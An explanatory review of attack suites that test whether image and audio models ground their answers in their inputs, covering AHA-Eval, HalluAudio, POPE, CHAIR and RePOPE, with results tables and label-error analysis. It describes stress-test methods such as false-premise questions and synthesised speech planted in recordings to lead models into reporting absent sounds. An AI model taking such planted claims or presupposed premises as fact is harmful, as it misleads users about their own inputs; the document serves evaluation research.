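# Attack suites that test whether multimodal models base their answers on their inputs

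## What it means to ground an answer in an input

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, sound or video along with text, and usually replies in text. People use such models to describe photographs, interpret medical scans and answer questions about recordings. A good reply depends on the picture or recording that came with the question. But these models also learn about the world from text, and the wording of a question often gives away its likely answer. A model can therefore answer fluently, and even correctly, without using the image. Researchers build sets of test items, called attack suites, to catch this. Some items ask about things that are absent from the input. In others, the researchers have swapped, damaged or withheld the input. They then check whether the model's answer changes as it should.

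### How a multimodal model is put together

Most multimodal models join networks that developers first trained separately. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. An encoder turns an image or a sound clip into a series of vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise its parts. A large language model, which has so far learned only from text, supplies the ability to answer questions. A small connector converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. Developers then train some or all of the joined system on text mixed with images or sound.

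Suppose a user sends a photograph and asks, "What colour is the banana?" A typical encoder might divide the photograph into a 16 × 16 grid and produce one vector for each of the 256 squares. The language model takes these vectors and the words of the question as a single sequence, and computes a probability for every possible next word. The image vectors need not affect the result. The words "colour" and "banana" are enough to make "yellow" likely, because the language model was trained on text in which bananas are yellow well before it was given any images.

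*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, tested whether the text-first order matters. The researchers took versions of a language model that had trained on between zero and 800 billion tokens (word pieces) of text, and trained each on the same further 200 billion tokens, half text and half visual material. The longer the text-only phase, the less attention the model gave the image when it wrote a caption. Attention here is the weighting by which a network draws on other parts of its sequence. All the runs had the same amount of visual training, so a shortage of it cannot explain the drop. Attention is only an indirect sign that a model is using the image, and the models were small by current standards.

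Some newer models depart from this recipe. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, contrast traditional "late fusion" with "early fusion", in which developers mix images and text from the first step of training, and note that early fusion is becoming more common. Google's Gemma-4 12B and Thinking Machines' Inkling go further by having no separate encoder, so patches of pixels and slices of sound enter the language model almost directly. Harwath and colleagues found that the first dozen layers of Gemma-4 12B still function as an encoder. These changes don't remove the problem, because a model trained on images from the start still learns from a great deal of text about yellow bananas.

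### Grounding, prior, hallucination and shortcut

An answer is grounded in an input if changing the relevant content of that input would change the answer. A single reply, however detailed, cannot establish this because it doesn't show what the system would have answered given a different input. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) states that a system whose outputs do not meaningfully shift when the image is missing is, by definition, not grounding its reasoning in the image.

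The prior is the answer a model would give from the question and its training alone, before using the image, sound or document. (Some researchers use "language prior" for a tendency instead. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) defines it as a model's reliance on statistical patterns in text.) Priors differ between models, so the prior is not always the common-sense answer. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between models' priors falls below 80%. They therefore measure each model's prior separately, by asking a multiple-choice question without the image and recording the answer. Then they add an image that shows something unusual. In one example, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum, and the question is what he wrote. Most of the leading models reply 114, the correct answer to the sum.

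Ma and colleagues' main measure, the prior adherence rate, takes the items that a model answers wrongly without the image and gives the share on which it repeats the same answer once it has the image. Among 24 models, the rate ran from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 72% for the smallest version of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model. The overall rate fell a good deal with size, for example from 63% to 37% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models, though Ma and colleagues fairly conclude that scale does not solve the problem.

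A hallucination is a statement about the input that the input does not support. *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for images, video and sound, counting both claims that the input contradicts and claims that it merely fails to support. It sorts hallucinations by whether the error concerns an object, an attribute such as colour, a relation between things, or an event. Asadi and colleagues treat cases with no input separately, using the term "mirage" for when a model describes an image it never received and shows no sign of doubt.

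Hallucination and lack of grounding overlap but are different faults. If a model answers "yellow" to every question about a banana's colour, its answer is ungrounded even when the banana is yellow, but it is not a hallucination in that case because the image supports it. Conversely, a model that mistakes a green banana in poor light for a brown one has hallucinated, though its answer may depend closely on the pixels. Counting false statements on ordinary images will therefore miss much ungrounded behaviour, because answers based on a good prior are usually correct.

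"Shortcut" is the older and more general term. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. The paper also recounts an experiment showing that animals use shortcuts, in which rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour were actually smelling the paint.

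For multimodal models, the shortcuts that matter are those that let a model answer correctly from its prior instead of its input. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a non-visual shortcut as any pattern that makes the visual input redundant in a task meant to measure visual understanding. Some of these patterns are facts about the world. A model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from what it knows about refrigerators. Others are accidental features of the test. In VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about video, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2".

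### One hundred bananas

Ordinary scoring can hide a model's failure to use the image. Suppose a test has 100 photographs of bananas, 90 yellow and ten green, each with the question "What colour is the banana?" A model that ignores the image and always answers "yellow" scores 90% overall, even though it gets every green banana wrong.

Reporting the green items separately would expose this model. It would not expose one that always answers "green", which would get all ten right. Pairs catch both. For each item the tester now uses two pictures of the same banana, one yellow and one green, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. Any model that ignores the image gives both pictures the same answer, so it scores 0%, whatever its favourite colour. (It still gets half of the individual pictures right, which is why the scoring has to be by pair. A model that guessed between the two colours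 at random would get a quarter of the pairs.)

Real models are better than this at colour. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured pictures of 575 everyday objects to make such things as blue strawberries. Asked "What color is this strawberry?", three fairly small models were right on 82% to 84% of the altered pictures, only slightly below their scores on the originals. Asked "What color are most strawberries?", they were right 84% to 87% of the time with a normal picture but only 38% to 47% with an altered one. The altered pictures changed their answers even though the question wasn't about the strawberry shown. The definition of grounding specifies relevant content because an answer about strawberries in general is no better grounded when it follows the picture.

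Counting tests come closer to the toy example. *CounterCount* (2026) reports a test of 16 models on pictures of familiar subjects, some with the usual number of a given part and others with an altered number. Accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, a drop that the first score alone would not have predicted. In most of the errors, the model gave the usual number. People still scored close to 100%, so the altered pictures were readable. All the images were synthetic, so it is uncertain how well the figures apply to photographs.

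### The same ideas in mathematics

Two quantities make this precise, one for the questions and one for the model. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, define both. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the correct answer. The first quantity is the conditional mutual information

$$I(A;V\mid Q) = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V).$$

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, measured here in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and the second is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. The difference is the information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides. If the question alone determines the answer, the difference is zero.

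In the banana test, the image removes all uncertainty, so the second term is zero. The first term is about 0.47 bits with a 90–10 split and exactly 1 bit with equal numbers of yellow and green bananas. Balancing the colours therefore roughly doubles the information the image provides, without changing the question or the task.

The second quantity is the grounding of a model, where θ stands for the model's internal settings:

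$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Q,V,V'}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid Q,V)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid Q,V')\big)\right].$$

To compute it, we take a question and independently draw two images, V and V′, from those that go with it. We run the model on each and record the probability it gives each possible answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and is zero only when they are identical. We then average the divergence over many questions and pairs of images. The average is zero if and only if the model's answer probabilities do not vary with the image.

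The model that always says "yellow" has a grounding of zero on any set of bananas. A model that gives 99% probability to the colour in the picture and 1% to the other colour has a grounding of about 1.2 bits on the 90–10 set, because two pictures drawn from that set differ in colour 18% of the time, and the divergence is about 6.5 bits when they do. On a balanced set, its grounding is about 3.2 bits.

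A positive G shows that an answer is grounded in the sense that the image affects it, but not that the answer is correct or based on the right part of the image. A model that reliably called yellow bananas green and green ones yellow would get every item wrong and have the same G as the good model. An answer that changed with the colour of the tablecloth would also raise G. To find out whether the image affects the answer in the right way, a tester has to change one known thing and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

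Together, the two quantities explain why a high benchmark score can be weak evidence of grounding. Where I(A;V|Q) is small, a model with no grounding can score almost as well as a perfect one, and Ahmed and colleagues prove that ordinary training can hardly distinguish between them. Both quantities are hard to measure on real data. The accuracy a model gains when it gets the image is only a rough stand-in for the first, because the gain also depends on the model and on how often guessing succeeds. Ahmed and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting their own figures as measurements of that quantity.

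Computing G requires the model's answer probabilities, which companies often do not release, so attack suites mostly use only the answers. Researchers who have the probabilities can also compare them with and without the image. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) does this word by word, using a different distance between the two sets of probabilities, and finds that the image's influence declines sharply as a reply gets longer.

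### The five parts of an attack suite

Suites differ widely in what they do to the input, but nearly all have the same parts. One example is *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (Seth, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a suite for testing models that answer questions about sound.

1. Source items with known content. In the toy these are photographs with a recorded colour. Seth and colleagues use sound clips that several people had described in writing, and keep only the clips whose descriptions agree.
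2. A generator of false or changed content. This could be an image editor that turns bananas green. In the audio suite it is a language model that reads the descriptions and proposes sounds that are not in the clip, such as a cow in an outdoor recording.
3. An attack template, which fixes how the false content reaches the model. A question can ask outright whether a dog is barking, or take a cow for granted and ask how many times it moos. In the banana test the question never changes and the picture does the work.
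4. A judge, which decides whether the reply accepted the false content. Matching one word is enough for bananas. Free-form replies need a human reader or, more often, another language model.
5. A score. The usual one is the attack success rate, the share of attack items on which the model accepts the false content, so lower is better. The model that always says "yellow" has a rate of 100% on the green bananas.

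A flaw in any part makes the result unreliable. If the people who described a clip left out a dog that barks in it, a model that correctly reports the dog is marked wrong. If every item asks about something absent, a model that denies everything gets a perfect score without using the sound. A positive control, which is a matched item where the thing asked about is present, fixes this second problem. The yellow half of each banana pair is a positive control.

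### Attacks without an enemy

The word "attack" comes from computer security, where it implies an adversary. NIST, the US standards agency, uses it this way in its guidelines on adversaries who try to make AI systems malfunction. The best-known attacks on language models are jailbreaks, in which someone designs a prompt to extract output the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon, and succeeds if the model produces it.

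The replies in these attack suites are usually harmless in themselves. Seth and colleagues played Gemini 3 Pro a clip of ocean waves and asked how far away the seagulls seemed to be. Estimating the distance is a failure only because the clip has no seagulls in it. The false premise is used to measure how far the answer depends on the recording.

The "attacker" may also be an ordinary user who has made a mistake. Asadi and colleagues mention people who forget to attach an image or whose upload fails, and Ahmed and colleagues mention a medical scan that reaches the wrong case and a screenshot that is out of date. Someone may also mistakenly believe they heard a gull. These people don't want to deceive the model, and they would want to know about the error. A safeguard that looks for hostile intent would miss these mistakes, so the model has to check the question against the input.

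## How the Audio Hallucination Attacks suite works

Researchers at the University of Maryland and Adobe released Audio Hallucination Attacks in March 2026 to test whether models that answer questions about sound check the recording before they reply. The test set, AHA-Eval, has about 6,600 questions, and every one concerns a sound that its recording should not contain. (The name is easy to confuse with others. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AHA*, describe a different benchmark that is also named AHA-Eval, and *AHa-Bench* is an older test made up mainly of yes/no questions.)

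### From a recording to an attack

The recordings come from AudioCaps and Clotho, two public collections of everyday sounds, and MusicCaps, a public collection of music. All three include written descriptions of their clips. Seth and colleagues used a language model to check these descriptions for consistency and kept the 8,000 clips that passed.

Gemini 3 Pro then proposed four sounds that were absent from each clip. Two fit the scene, such as seagulls in a recording of ocean waves, and Seth and colleagues call these "adversarial". The other two were random, such as a flushing toilet in a recording of a helicopter. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the models under test, so it was tested on questions shaped by its own predictions of which sounds belong in a scene.

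The suite uses two queries for each absent sound, one explicit and one implicit. For the clip of ocean waves, the explicit query is whether seagulls are audible, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered that they are not. The implicit query is how far away the seagulls seem to be, which assumes that they are audible, and Gemini 3 Pro responded by describing seagulls. Because the clip and model were the same and only the question changed, poor audio perception is unlikely to explain the wrong answer.

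Seth and colleagues also attack through the audio. They use a speech synthesiser to read out a sentence such as "So, I can hear a dog barking" and add this speech to the start of a clip that has no dog in it. Then they ask the model about the recording. In every case, a language model judges whether the reply treats the absent sound as real.

The procedure depends on the sounds really being absent, but a clip's written description can omit sounds that are in it. One example on the suite's project page is a hip hop track whose description lists a snare, a kick drum and crash cymbals, and the supposedly absent sound is a hi-hat. In another example, it is the drum machine in a dancehall track. Both instruments are standard in their genres, and someone describing the music could easily have left them out. Qwen3-Omni described the hi-hat and Gemini 3 Pro described the drum machine, and both may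 have been right. This problem affects plausible sounds far more than random ones, because a sound that fits the scene is more likely to be in it, so the rates for random sounds are more reliable.

### What the six models did

Seth and colleagues tested two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 4 Audio, and four open ones. The open models were NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, and R1-AQA, a version of Alibaba's older Qwen2-Audio tuned with reinforcement learning. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

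| Model | Planted speech | Random sound, explicit | Random sound, implicit | Plausible sound, explicit | Plausible sound, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-AQA | No | 71.68 | 79.97 | 80.14 | 77.63 |
| | Yes | 10.52 | 96.49 | 10.47 | 93.22 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | No | 23.58 | 68.74 | 28.32 | 79.19 |
| | Yes | 68.87 | 59.59 | 94.57 | 96.71 |
| Qwen3-Omni | No | 22.63 | 76.25 | 21.35 | 85.99 |
| | Yes | 40.69 | 91.71 | 47.87 | 95.72 |
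| Audio Flamingo 3 | No | 1.90 | 87.05 | 15.63 | 89.03 |
| | Yes | 58.50 | 98.66 | 58.24 | 99.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 10.88 | 59.67 | 22.02 | 71.07 |
| | Yes | 26.19 | 67.01 | 38.82 | 79.65 |
| GPT 4 Audio | No | 24.35 | 84.37 | 64.34 | 90.67 |
| | Yes | 74.43 | 64.74 | 96.32 | 95.93 |

The clearest result is that presupposing a random sound raises every model's rate when there is no planted speech. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rises from 10.88% to 59.67%, and Audio Flamingo 3's from 1.90% to 87.05%. For four of the six models, the increase is between 45 and 60 points. R1-AQA's rate rises by only eight points because it already accepts most absent sounds when asked about them directly.

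These figures also give a rough minimum for how often a model contradicts itself. Seth and colleagues wrote both kinds of question for each absent sound. If the test set kept both, Gemini 3 Pro denied at least about 49% of the random sounds (59.67 minus 10.88) when asked directly but accepted them when the question assumed they were present. For Audio Flamingo 3, the minimum is 85%.

Plausibility matters much less when the question presupposes the sound. Without planted speech, switching from random to plausible sounds raises GPT 4 Audio's rate by 40 points on explicit queries but by only six on implicit ones. Audio Flamingo 3 accepts 87% of random sounds and 89% of plausible ones when the query is implicit. The false answers therefore seem to come mostly from the question's wording and little from knowledge of the scene. If the models were mainly guessing what usually occurs in a scene,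 they should accept the sound of a toilet in a helicopter far less often than that of seagulls at the beach. Seth and colleagues say that the models skip checking whether the sound exists, and they report that Qwen2.5-Omni pays less attention to the audio on implicit queries.

### Checking the claims against the table

The table allows 24 comparisons between explicit and implicit queries within the same row and sound type, and the implicit query has the higher success rate in 20 of them. Three of the four exceptions involve planted speech. In these, the explicit query succeeds more often against GPT 4 Audio for both types of sound, and against Qwen2.5-Omni for random sounds (68.87% compared with 59.59%). The fourth exception is R1-AQA on plausible sounds without planted speech.

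Plausible sounds beat random ones in 19 of 24 comparisons. R1-AQA accounts for three of the five exceptions, and Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 account for one each. The difference in each exception is at most 3.3 points, so plausibility made little or no difference in those cases.

The headline figure is a bigger puzzle. Seth and colleagues summarise their results by giving attack success rates of 95.35% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 79.65% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini figure is in the table, as that model's highest rate. The Audio Flamingo figure is not. That model's highest rate is 99.19%, and no simple average of any selection of its eight rates comes to 95.35%. The project page repeats both the table and the headline without an explanation, so the discrepancy stands. (It also counts 6,600 questions, where the paper's abstract has 6,500.)

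Even the Gemini figure needs care, because it describes the worst of eight conditions. Averaged over all eight, the rate is 47% for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for Audio Flamingo 3, but the attacks are so different that these averages aren't very meaningful either. The random, implicit rate without planted speech is a better single measure of presupposition alone. It is 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and 87% for Audio Flamingo 3.

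### Two different explicit questions

For explicit queries, the difference between a model's two rows in the table doesn't isolate the effect of the planted speech, because the question changes too. Without planted speech, the model gets a yes/no question about the absent sound. With it, the model gets an open request to describe every sound in the recording, which doesn't name the absent sound.

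R1-AQA accepts 72% of random absent sounds on yes/no questions, but only 11% when the audio contains false speech, such as a woman claiming to hear a siren, and the prompt asks for a description. The rate probably drops because R1-AQA tends to answer "yes", which it can't do when asked for a description. The false speech is unlikely to have made the model more careful.

The explicit rates with planted speech are informative on their own. Without the planted sentence, a model asked to describe a helicopter recording would rarely mention a toilet, so that sentence is almost certainly why GPT 4 Audio accepts 74% of random sounds in this condition. An "explicit" query here is no longer a direct question about whether the sound exists, which also helps explain why explicit queries sometimes produce higher rates than implicit ones in this condition.

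On random sounds with implicit queries, adding false speech lowers the rate for GPT 4 Audio from 84% to 65%, and for Qwen2.5-Omni from 69% to 60%. Both drops are odd, because a second false cue ought to make the premise more convincing. The implicit questions may differ between the two conditions, since many of the examples with planted speech are about when a sound occurs, whereas the seagull question is about distance. The judge may also have treated some replies about the speaker's words as correct.

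The project page has 13 worked examples, all with planted speech, and six seem to be mislabeled. Four open requests for a description are labeled "implicit", and two questions about when a siren appears are labeled "explicit". This may be a mistake in preparing the page, but if the same labels were used in scoring, the explicit and implicit rates with planted speech partly mix the two types of question.

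### Speech is part of the recording

A planted sentence becomes part of the audio the model has to describe. If a woman in the recording says that she can hear a piano, a faithful description should mention that she says so. The judge therefore has to distinguish replies that report her claim from replies that accept it as true.

Some of the published replies clearly describe sounds that aren't in the recording. In one example, only singing and a low rumble follow the planted sentence about a dog. Gemini 3 Pro quoted the sentence correctly but added that a dog barks in the background throughout the clip. In another, it transcribed the sentence about a piano and then reported two short piano phrases. That recording contains bells, which Gemini 3 Pro could have mistaken for a piano, but that would still be an error.

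Five of the 13 examples ask when the absent sound occurs, and these questions are more ambiguous. Audio Flamingo 3 placed a toilet at 1.7 to 2.7 seconds, birds at 1.1 to 1.9 seconds and a police siren at 1.2 to 2.2 seconds. Gemini 3 Pro placed a guitar between the first and third seconds, and Qwen3-Omni placed a siren in the first second. All five answers fall at the start of the clip, where the planted sentence is, so the models probably gave the time when the speaker names the sound.

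Those answers are wrong because they treat the spoken word "siren" as the sound of a siren. Yet they appear to depend closely on the recording. If the sentence had come at the end of the clip, the reported times would probably have moved with it. A model that ignored the audio would be immune to planted speech. A misleading question can therefore reveal that a model neglects the recording, but misleading speech can reveal a different fault, in which the model uses the recording but confuses a claim about a sound with the sound itself.

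A cleaner experiment would ask the model the same yes/no question with and without the planted speech. It would also include clips where the speaker mentions a sound that is present in the audio, and clips where she talks about something unrelated. Comparing these conditions would isolate the effect of the false claim.

### Earlier tests that asked directly

Audio researchers had already found, using simpler questions, that models report sounds that aren't there. *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2024) introduced the dataset that *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* (Hsu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) calls Audio Hallucination QA. The dataset uses clips from AudioCaps, and its questions ask only whether a given sound is present. Each version has about 30,000 questions, half with the answer "yes" and half with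 the answer "no".

The three versions differ in how they choose the absent sounds. One picks them at random, one takes the most frequent sounds in the whole dataset, and one takes the sounds that most often accompany those in the clip. The third version's sounds resemble the plausible sounds in AHA-Eval, but it chooses them by counting how often sounds occur together, while Seth and colleagues rely on Gemini.

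The main finding was a strong tendency to answer "yes". Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" to 83% of the questions in the random version, even when instructed to focus on the audio. In *TAD*, Chang, Si and colleagues (2026) tested the same model again and scored present and absent sounds separately. The model answered correctly for 92.0% of the present sounds, but only 26.6% of the absent sounds chosen at random and 21.7% of the absent sounds that usually accompany those in the clip.

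Chang and colleagues also replaced each recording with silence of the same length, which measures the model's prior directly. Qwen2-Audio still leaned towards "yes" on most questions, about as strongly for absent sounds as for present ones. R1-AQA, which is derived from Qwen2-Audio, seems to have inherited this prior. Qwen2-Audio wrongly accepted 73% of random absent sounds in this test, and R1-AQA accepted 72% of them in AHA-Eval.

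A follow-up, *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?* (Kuan and Lee, 2024), used pairs of recordings. Kuan and Lee mixed several sounds over a background recording and made a second version without one of them. They asked the same question about that sound for both versions.

Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" to 92% of the questions and got 3.8% of the pairs right. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "yes" to only 4% and correctly denied nearly 97% of the absent sounds, which would give it an excellent (low) attack success rate, but it got only 2.2% of the pairs right. The best system, which passed a written description of the audio to a text-only model, got 16.3%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing.

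### HalluAudio

In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range, with 5,720 questions about speech, everyday sounds and music. They generated the questions from templates, and three researchers checked them in several rounds, which makes the answers more trustworthy than ones inferred from captions alone. Many questions are about whether two voices overlap, which of two sounds is louder, or how often a speaker uses a word, rather than whether a sound exists. About half the questions belong to contrasting sets, in which a small change to the question or the audio changes the right answer.

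Most of the questions are direct, but 364 of the speech items work like implicit queries. Some ask what the woman says in a recording with no woman in it, and others ask what the speaker says when there is only noise. On the noise items, 10 of the 11 models scored below 10%. GPT-4o-Audio answered one noise item with an invented passage on the cost of higher education, and Qwen2-Audio answered it with a sentence about children talking by a door.

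A low score in HalluAudio does not always mean that a model invented something, because refusals also count as errors. When asked what the woman says, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded with a request for the recording. Either the audio did not reach the model or the model did not detect it, and neither failure is the same as making up a quotation. Gemini averaged only 17% on speech. The best speech average was 53%, by Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio, which also led on music with 76%. Qwen2.5-Omni was best on everyday sounds, with 85%.

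Some of the music scores look suspicious for another reason. Seven of the ten models scored exactly 0% or 100% when asked which of two sounds is louder. This would happen if nearly all the items had the same right answer and each model always gave the same reply.

Zhao and colleagues also reworded 1,000 questions without changing their meaning, and the accuracy of five models changed by less than two points. The large effect of implicit queries in AHA-Eval is therefore less likely to come from a general sensitivity to phrasing, and seems to come from the assumptions built into the questions.

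HalluAudio also has questions about both sounds that are present and random absent ones, which provides the positive control that Seth and colleagues don't report. *SpotSound* (2026), a project on locating sounds in time, provides this control too, with yes/no questions of both kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Source | Sound present | Sound absent |
|---|---|---|---|
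| Qwen2-Audio | Chang and colleagues | 92.0 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Zhao and colleagues | 97.6 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | *SpotSound* | 55.5 | 78.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | Zhao and colleagues | 93.6 | 6.4 |
| Kimi-Audio | *SpotSound* | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Zhao and colleagues | 27.0 | 83.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | *SpotSound* | 85.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Zhao and colleagues | 88.0 | 98.2 |
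| GPT-4o-Audio | Zhao and colleagues | 95.4 | 39.8 |

A model's answers vary with the test. Qwen2-Audio accepts nearly everything in two of these tests and leans slightly towards "no" in the third. Qwen2.5-Omni rejects 98% of random absent sounds here, although it accepted 24% of them in AHA-Eval. The clips, wording and scoring all differ between tests, so an attack success rate applies only to a particular model on a particular suite.

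*SpotSound* and HalluAudio suggest different explanations for the most striking contrast in AHA-Eval, Audio Flamingo 3's rise from 1.90% to 87.05%. In *SpotSound*, the model is good at recognising both present and absent sounds. If that holds in general, it could detect that the random sounds were missing but accepted the question's premise anyway. In HalluAudio, it misses most of the sounds that are present, which suggests that it often answers "no" regardless. The contrast would then come from tendencies to deny sounds when asked about them and accept them when told about them, neither of which requires the recording. Both explanations count against the model, but only the first implies that it had the right information and failed to use it.

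### Newer models

The latest model in the published AHA-Eval results is Gemini 3 Pro. The closest evidence on later models comes from *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models in September, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google released in August. It has 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 clips. Half concern outside knowledge, such as who recorded a sound. The other half contain a false premise about the clip. Some of these are implicit queries in the sense used here, such as how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. Others get a detail wrong or deny something that is in the clip.

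All ten models gave unsupported answers to more than half of the false-premise questions about music and everyday sounds. Across all the questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a rate of 36.5%, practically the same as the much older Qwen2.5-Omni at 36.1%. These rates mix several kinds of question and count any unsupported claim in the reply, so they aren't comparable with those in AHA-Eval. But they provide no evidence that newer models have stopped accepting false premises about sound.

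All ten models did best on speech. Soi and colleagues suggest that spoken words give a model explicit evidence for checking the premise of a false-premise question, whereas with music and everyday sounds it has to interpret audio that contains no words.

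## Image tests that ask about absent objects

The audio suites borrowed much of their design from tests of image models. The three ways of choosing absent sounds in Audio Hallucination QA, for example, match those of POPE, an image benchmark from 2023. POPE was meant to improve on an older measure called CHAIR. Newer image suites also include questions that presuppose an absent object, so researchers can check which of the audio results hold for images.

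### CHAIR counts absent objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied how far captioning systems relied on the image. They used COCO, a public collection of photographs for which people have written captions and outlined every object from 80 categories. Their measure, CHAIR, compares the objects mentioned in a system's caption with those in the photograph. A program looks up each word in a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as present if either the outlines or the human captions include it. The researchers needed both because the outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, and people leave many objects out of their captions.

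CHAIR gives two scores, one for objects and one for whole captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

One system described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is absent, so the caption scores 1/3 on the first measure and counts as a failure on the second.

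Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions mentioned an absent object, depending on the system. Training a system to score higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, often increased this share. For one system, TopDown, this training raised the CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2 and the share of captions with an absent object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Rohrbach and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict each word of a caption from the words before it, without the image. After "A plate of food with broccoli and a", the word it rated most likely was "fork". A captioning system had also written "fork", although the picture showed no fork. The systems that hallucinated most tended to make errors that the language model also predicted, which is early evidence that they were relying on a prior.

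CHAIR depends heavily on how much a model writes. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) asked an early open model, mPLUG-Owl, for a "short caption" and then for a "brief description" of the same pictures. The average length nearly tripled, and the share of captions with an absent object rose from 25% to 77%. A model can also score well by leaving objects out. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) asked for detailed descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned an absent object in 52% of its descriptions and the newer Qwen2.5-VL in only 26%, but Qwen2.5-VL also mentioned only 55% of the objects that were present, compared with 75% for LLaVA-1.5.

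### POPE asks yes or no

Li and colleagues replaced captions with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They took 500 COCO photographs and wrote six questions about each, three about objects that were present and three about absent ones. The questions about present objects act as positive controls. POPE has three versions of 3,000 questions each, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

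- The random version draws them from all the categories that nobody outlined in the photograph.
- The popular version takes the three most common categories in the whole dataset that are missing from the photograph.
- The adversarial version takes the three missing categories that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

The last two versions are based on which absent objects models mentioned in captions. Roughly half of these were among the ten most common objects in COCO, and more than half were among the ten that most often appear with something that is in the picture.

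InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, correctly answered 88.7% of the questions in the random version, 81.4% in the popular version and 74.4% in the adversarial version. Three of the other models answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions. POPE's main score, F1, combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model identifies. This partly hides the tendency to answer "yes", because a model that always does so gets 66.7%.

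Some models' tendency to say "yes" to almost everything weakens one of the arguments for POPE, that its scores change little when the question is reworded. Li and colleagues worded the question in four ways, and LLaVA's F1 varied by only two points, far less than its CHAIR score under four different caption prompts. But LLaVA was one of these models, and such a model gets about the same F1 however the question is worded. Their comparison of InstructBLIP's answers with its captions is more convincing. InstructBLIP said "no" to 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions, and "yes" to all 664 objects that its captions mentioned.

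### Errors in POPE's labels

POPE's labels are based on object outlines that people drew for COCO, and those people made mistakes. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on a label for each question. The table gives the percentage of original labels they found wrong or ambiguous.

| Original label | Version | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
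| Present | All three | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| Absent | Random | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Absent | Popular | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Absent | Adversarial | 2.2 | 7.3 |

Nearly a quarter of the "present" objects were absent or doubtful. Most of the wrong labels named a similar object, such as broccoli for parsley or a motorcycle for a scooter. Objects wrongly listed as absent were usually hard to spot, like a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Among "absent" objects, problems were about six times as common in the adversarial version as in the random one. As with AHA-Eval's plausible sounds, an object that suits a scene is more likely to be in it.

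Correcting POPE's labels moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth of 17 models on average F1. The correction also happened to create a test of look-alikes, the roughly 140 absent objects that POPE had listed as present because COCO's human annotators had mistaken something else for them. Under the old labels, InternVL2.5-26B had accepted 60 of the 1,500 random absent objects, or 4%. Under the new labels it had 111 false acceptances. At least 51 of these were look-alikes, so the model accepted more than a third of them.

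Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent failures. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that first tries to answer from a single view of the image. Under POPE's labels, 234 of these first answers are wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of those are right and another 41 are removed as ambiguous, which leaves 56 real errors.

### HalluScope separates the question from the scene

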